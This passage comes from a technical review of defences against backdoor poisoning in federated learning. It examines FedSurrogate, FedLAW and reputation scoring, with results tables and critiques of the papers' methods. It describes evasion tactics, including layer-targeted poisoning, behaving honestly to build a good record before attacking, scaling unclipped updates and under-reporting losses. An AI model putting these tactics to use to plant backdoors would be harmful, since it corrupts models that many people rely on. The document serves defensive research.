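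Their results for filters include malicious shares above and below that figure. When a filter left a malicious share of about 15% or more, the ASR was usually close to its undefended level. When AlignIns left a share of 7.4% on MNIST, the ASR was 5.1%. There are no results between these shares, and the 7.4% case involved a distributed attack and a defence that also clips, so these figures can't show whether a weight of 0.3 would have stopped the attacks.

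## Can a defence use both?

FLAME's server filters out some updates and clips the rest, which is a form of down-weighting. RepGuard's server drops four of ten clients and weights the others by score. Both servers remove flagged updates entirely. In newer designs, the server may remove only some layers of an update, learn the weights along with the model, or change how it treats a client as evidence builds up over many rounds.

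### Removing layers instead of clients

A backdoor tends to change a few layers of a network much more than the rest. FedSurrogate, a defence Abacha and colleagues published in May 2026, uses this to keep part of a suspicious update. The server replaces the suspect layers with those of an honest client and gives the other layers less weight.

It chooses the layers again in each round. For every layer, the server measures the cosine distance between each pair of clients' changes and averages the distances. It treats the five layers with the highest averages as critical. The reasoning is that malicious clients change these layers to make the model give the attacker's chosen answer when the trigger is present, while honest clients do not. But honest clients' changes also differ when their data differ, so a layer can be selected without containing a backdoor.

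The server then groups the clients with HDBSCAN, the clustering algorithm in FLAME, but compares only the critical layers. The largest cluster, which must have at least eleven of the twenty clients, forms the trusted group, and the server treats the rest as suspicious.

The next stage corrects mistakes in both groups. The server scores every client on a fixed set of middle and late layers, so that scores from different rounds are comparable:

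score = cosine of the angle between (client's model − average model) and the average update

It rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1 and averages each client's scores over the rounds so far. A trusted client with an unusually high score becomes a suspect. A suspect returns to the trusted group if its score is at or below

cut-off = min(0.4, median score of the suspects)

The paper's text contradicts this rule by saying that honest clients score high, probably because of a flipped sign. *FedGrad* (Nguyen, Wong and colleagues, 2023, a different team from FLAME's) introduced the score using the average gradient instead of the average update. The gradient and the update point in opposite directions, and in FedGrad a high score marks a suspicious client. Anyone rebuilding FedSurrogate from its description would first have to work out which sign is correct.

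In the twenty-client round, the detector flags four malicious clients and five honest ones. If the five honest clients have the lowest scores of the nine, the median is the highest honest score, and the server rescues exactly those five, provided they also score 0.4 or less. The fixed limit of 0.4 matters when most suspects are attackers, because the median test alone would still rescue about half of the suspects.

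The median rule can treat honest clients as malicious even when nobody attacks. If all nine suspects are honest, the server rescues at most five and treats the rest as malicious, barring tied scores. Abacha and colleagues wanted the defence to behave like ordinary averaging in rounds without an attack, but every test they report of it has at least 10% malicious clients.

For each remaining suspect, the server finds a donor, the trusted client whose critical layers point in the most similar direction, and copies the donor's critical layers into the suspect's update. It then averages everything with these weights:

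| Client | What enters the average | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted by the clustering | Its own update | 1 |
| Rescued | Its own update | 0.7 |
| Still suspected | The donor's critical layers and its own other layers | 0.3 |

If the rescue works perfectly in the twenty-client round, the weights add up to 15.7. The malicious clients' share of the weight is zero in the critical layers and 7.6% in the others. The effective number of honest clients in those other layers is 15.6, compared with 11 if the server removed all nine suspects.

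Abacha and colleagues say that replacement avoids the smaller sample that exclusion would leave. This is doubtful for the critical layers, because a copy of a donor's layers contains nothing new. If all four attackers resemble one another and share a donor, that donor's weight rises to 2.2 and the effective number in the critical layers falls to 14.3. Leaving the suspects' critical layers out of the average would keep it at 15.6. The suspects would then have a weight, on the scale from zero to one, of zero in the five critical layers and 0.3 in the rest.

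The published method also sets no limit on the length of an update, so without added clipping an attacker could enlarge the other layers of its update to make up for the weight of 0.3.

### How well FedSurrogate worked

Abacha and colleagues tested FedSurrogate in the same twenty-client setup as the seven published defences. The accuracy and attack success rate (ASR) in this table are averages over the full-trigger, distributed and Neurotoxin attacks, and the last two columns give the range.

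| Dataset | FedAvg accuracy | FedSurrogate accuracy | FedSurrogate ASR | Malicious clients flagged | Honest clients flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.2% | 99.1% | 0.1% | 99.5–100% | 1.1–1.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 90.1% | 88.8% | 0.2% | 99.8–100% | 1.1–1.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.1% | 87.7% | 1.8% | 99.0–99.8% | 5.2–9.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 69.8% | 66.7% | 0.2% | 98.8–99.8% | 2.3–7.9% |

The detector is so good here that plain removal would also leave almost no malicious share. An ablation on CIFAR-10 suggests that the detector mattered more than the treatment of suspicious updates. The rescue stage added 1.56 points of accuracy, more than any other component, including layer replacement.

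Choosing donors by direction instead of straight-line distance raised accuracy from 85.86% to 87.92%, and the ASR was about 1.6% either way. This gain is larger than the rescue stage's, although the donor affects only five layers of a few clients, with a weight of 0.3. There is only one figure for each setting, so some of the difference may be chance.

They also varied the limit of 0.4 in the rescue rule. The rule left 24.7% of honest clients flagged at a limit of 0.1, about 15% at 0.3 and 3.7% at 0.4, where the server still caught 99.8% of the attackers. At 0.5, the server missed more attackers. The researchers chose 0.4 based on these results. The test used CIFAR-10, one of the datasets in the main comparison, and a real server could not run it.

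The defence kept the attack success rate between 1.39% and 2.49% as the number of clients grew from 20 to 100, with a fifth of them malicious. Accuracy fell from 87.92% to 77.44%, but FedAvg's accuracy without an attack also fell, from 89.20% to 79.95%, because each client had fewer images.

In three further attacks, the attacker had full knowledge of the defence. In the LP attack, malicious clients swap layers between a clean and a poisoned model to find the layers that matter most to the backdoor, then poison only those. In the cosine attack (CSA), each malicious client first trains an honest model, then trains the backdoor with a penalty for departing from the honest direction in any layer. The critical-layer attack (CLA) also keeps only the few backdoored layers that look most honest and takes the rest from the honest model.

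| Attack | ASR, CIFAR-10 | ASR, CIFAR-100 | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 | Honest clients flagged, CIFAR-10 | Honest clients flagged, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LP | 1.08% | 0.18% | 84.69% | 63.81% | 16.4% | 1.8% |
| CSA | 1.28% | 0.26% | 87.54% | 66.80% | 9.9% | 2.8% |
| CLA | 2.54% | 0.22% | 87.59% | 66.51% | 3.1% | 1.2% |

The claim that FedSurrogate flags fewer than 10% of honest clients does not hold for the LP attack on CIFAR-10. The low attack success rates are harder to interpret, because the paper does not report how often these attacks succeed against an undefended server. The server caught 95.5% of the malicious clients under the LP attack on CIFAR-10 and at least 99.8% in the other five tests, so the attacks did not disguise them very well. None of the three attacks exploits the averaging of scores over rounds, for example by having a client behave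 honestly until it has a good record.

FedSurrogate fails when attackers approach half of the clients. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate stayed below 1.6% with up to 35% of clients malicious, then rose to 15.32% at 40% and 74.94% at 45%. This is probably because the trusted cluster must contain at least eleven of the twenty clients. At 45%, only eleven clients are honest, so if even one of them looks unusual and is left out, the cluster has to include an attacker. Accuracy on clean images stayed at 84% to 85%, so it did not reveal the failure.

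### Learning the weights with the model

Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, treat the weights as something to optimise. Their method, FedLAW, looks for the model and the weights that together give the smallest weighted training loss:

minimise Σ wᵢ × (client i's loss)

The weights must add up to 1, no weight may exceed a cap t, and at most s weights may be above zero. Without the last two conditions, the server could put all the weight on the single client with the lowest loss.

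Plain removal is this method with s = n − f and t = 1/(n − f), where f is the number of attackers the server expects among n clients. With twenty clients and four expected attackers, at most sixteen weights can be above zero and none can exceed 1/16. The weights must add up to 1, so all sixteen must equal 1/16. The server therefore removes four clients and counts the rest equally. Raising the cap to 1/10 lets the weights differ, and ten clients could then hold all the weight.

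Each update of the model takes two exchanges with the clients. The clients first send gradients for the current model, and the server uses the current weights to compute a trial model. It sends this out, and the clients return their losses on it and a second set of gradients. The server then scores each client:

score = current weight + β × (α × agreement − reported loss)

Here α is the step size for the model and β is the step size for the weights. Agreement measures how well the client's first gradient matches the weighted average of the second gradients. The server keeps the s highest scores, moves them to the nearest set of weights that satisfies the constraints, and applies those weights to the first gradients. So a client loses weight if its gradient disagrees with that average or if it reports a high loss.

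Parsa and colleagues argue that weighting the remaining clients equally after removal is a poor choice, because those clients may have many examples of some classes and few of others. Their experiments make this imbalance extreme. They divide 200 clients into ten groups, one for each class, and in the more uneven setting each image has a 90% chance of going to its own class's group. Attackers fill whole groups, so when 40% of clients are malicious, they make up four groups. If the defence removes exactly the malicious clients, the remaining clients hold about 96% of the images in each of their own six classes, but only 7% of the images in each of the other four.

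But new weights can't repair that imbalance, because each lost class makes up about 1.1% of every honest client's data, whichever surviving group the client belongs to. The four lost classes therefore make up about 4.4% of the weighted data whatever the weights are. The rule could also make things worse elsewhere, since honest clients with rare data usually have a high loss, which lowers their weight.

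In practice the weights hardly differed. The researchers set s from the true number of attackers and the cap at 1/(s − 10), so with 120 honest clients no weight could be more than 9% above an equal share. FedLAW was therefore close to plain removal in these tests, and its results mostly reflect how well it chose which clients to remove.

Those results are for attacks on overall accuracy. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 in the more uneven setting with 40% of clients malicious.

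| Attack | FedLAW | Best other defence | FedAvg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 58.9% | 53.6% | 41.2% |
| Reversed gradients | 59.4% | 56.2% | 10.0% |
| Black square with random labels | 59.9% | 59.7% | 55.9% |
| Reversed gradients, then random models | 60.0% | 59.0% | 39.5% |
| LIE (also called ALIE) | 28.3% | 34.1% | 33.0% |

Parsa and colleagues call the black-square attack a backdoor, but the attackers give the marked images random labels, so there is no target label and no ASR to measure. Under the LIE attack, which keeps malicious updates within the normal spread of honest ones, undefended FedAvg beat FedLAW in all eight CIFAR-10 settings and by up to 14 points on MNIST. The paper reports how many attackers FedLAW caught for the other four attacks, but not for LIE.

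This matters for backdoors, which also depend on ordinary-looking updates. Parsa and colleagues reason that an attacker whose gradients agree with the honest ones is too weak to do much damage. That may be true of overall accuracy, but small updates can build up a backdoor over many rounds. Their proof that the method resists attackers covers only the equal-weight setting, which is plain removal, and assumes that the server limits the length of malicious updates.

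The weights usually settled within 20 rounds, so the researchers stopped updating them after that. The extra communication added only 20 exchanges to a run of 200 or 400. But frozen weights can't respond to an attacker who behaves well for the first 20 rounds, so the researchers suggest updating them again from time to time if attacks may start late.

FedLAW also depends on losses that the clients report themselves, so an attacker can report a low loss to offset a gradient that points in the wrong direction. The server can discard implausibly low losses. In a test where attackers understated their losses, the malicious clients' weights still fell close to zero, but took longer to do so.

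### Remembering clients across rounds

If a server can recognise clients across rounds, it can let an honest client recover from a bad round or ban a client permanently. The FedGrad defence, which removes suspicious updates, allows a simple form of recovery. A client scores 0.25 for each round when the filters flag it and 1 for each round when they do not. If its average score over all its rounds is above 0.75, the server ignores the flag and keeps its update.

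This rule clears any client that the filters flag in fewer than a third of its rounds. Nguyen and colleagues found that, on CIFAR-10 under the edge-case attack, it reduced the share of honest clients rejected from 43% to 30%, and the server still caught every attacker. Accuracy rose from 81.75% to 82.13%. The rule does not clear a client whose unusual data make it look suspicious in half of its rounds. This may be why FedGrad still rejected at least 43% of honest clients throughout the tests by Abacha and colleagues.

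Attackers can earn a good record too. Suppose a malicious client behaves honestly for 50 rounds and then attacks every round, and the filters flag it each time. Its average stays above 0.75 for the next 24 rounds, so the server accepts 24 poisoned updates that its filters had caught. A client that attacks every fourth round would never lose its protection. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Framework with Post-Quantum Secure Aggregation* (Rahmati and Rahmati, 2026) makes the general point that scoring clients by their history assumes consistent behaviour, and that an attacker who alternates between honest and malicious updates may get around it.

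Their own framework is for organisations that share data on threats to power grids, transport networks and factories, and it uses a reputation score to exclude some of them. They report that it detects threats with 96.8% accuracy and withstands up to 40% malicious participants. Those figures are for the whole system, which also changes the cryptography and the averaging, so they don't show how much the exclusion contributed.

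A permanent ban is most useful when the detector sometimes misses. If the detector catches an attacker in three rounds out of four, removal alone lets through a quarter of the attacker's updates. Banning clients after three flags in a row would soon end the attack. But bans magnify false positives. If a detector flags each honest client at random in 31% of rounds, the same rule would ban about 89% of honest clients within 100 rounds. If it flags them in 9% of rounds, the rule would ban about 6%.

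A ban also works only if the attacker can't return under a new name. An attacker with many false identities, the kind of attacker FoolsGold was built to stop, can switch to another as soon as one has a bad record.

### A few hospitals or millions of phones

A server can collect more history on a client the more often it sees that client. A client's expected number of appearances is the number of rounds times the share of clients the server picks in each round.

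| Setting | Clients in total | Clients per round | Expected appearances in 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedSurrogate's main tests | 20 | 20 | 100 |
| Dao and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Dao and colleagues, FEMNIST | 3,550 | 30 | 0.8 |
| McMahan and colleagues, next-word model | 500,000 | 200 | 0.04 |

In the last setting, a client would wait 2,500 rounds on average between appearances, but the model reached its target in only 35 rounds. For a client that appears once, the FedGrad average is either 0.25 or 1, depending only on the current flag, and the averaged score in FedSurrogate is just the score from that round. FedGrad also keeps a history of how similar each pair of clients has been, which it can update only when both take part in the same round. With 100 clients and ten per round, a given pair takes part together about once in 110 rounds.

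The combined designs are best suited to a small group of known institutions. The same clients take part in every round, a contract or licence makes a new identity hard to obtain, and the server can manage a second exchange. Parsa and colleagues had hospitals and financial institutions in mind, and kept a weight for each client from round to round. Institutions are also likely to hold unique data, so recovering a wrongly flagged client matters more. The evidence for FedSurrogate comes from this kind of setting, with every client present and no more than 35% of them malicious.

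This is harder with very few clients. With the four airline operators in Mitra and colleagues' study, FedSurrogate would need three to form its trusted cluster, and two operators with an unusual type of engine fault could prevent that. Personalized final layers, which helped most in that study, don't require a majority cluster.

With millions of phones, the server has to judge each update on its own, and if the system uses secure aggregation, it usually can't see individual updates. FedSurrogate and FedLAW both need to see them. FedLAW would also need the same phones to stay connected for the second exchange, and its server would have to store two full gradients for each client in the round, or 400 million numbers for 200 clients and a million parameters.

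Partial weights help less when the clients are phones, because one phone's data can often stand in for another's, as FLAME's small loss of accuracy on FEMNIST suggested, and the server can invite more clients to replace those it removes. Removing suspicious updates and then clipping the rest therefore reduces accuracy only slightly on average, but the loss is larger for people whose data are rare. If clients appear only once, the server has no past record to help it distinguish these people from attackers.
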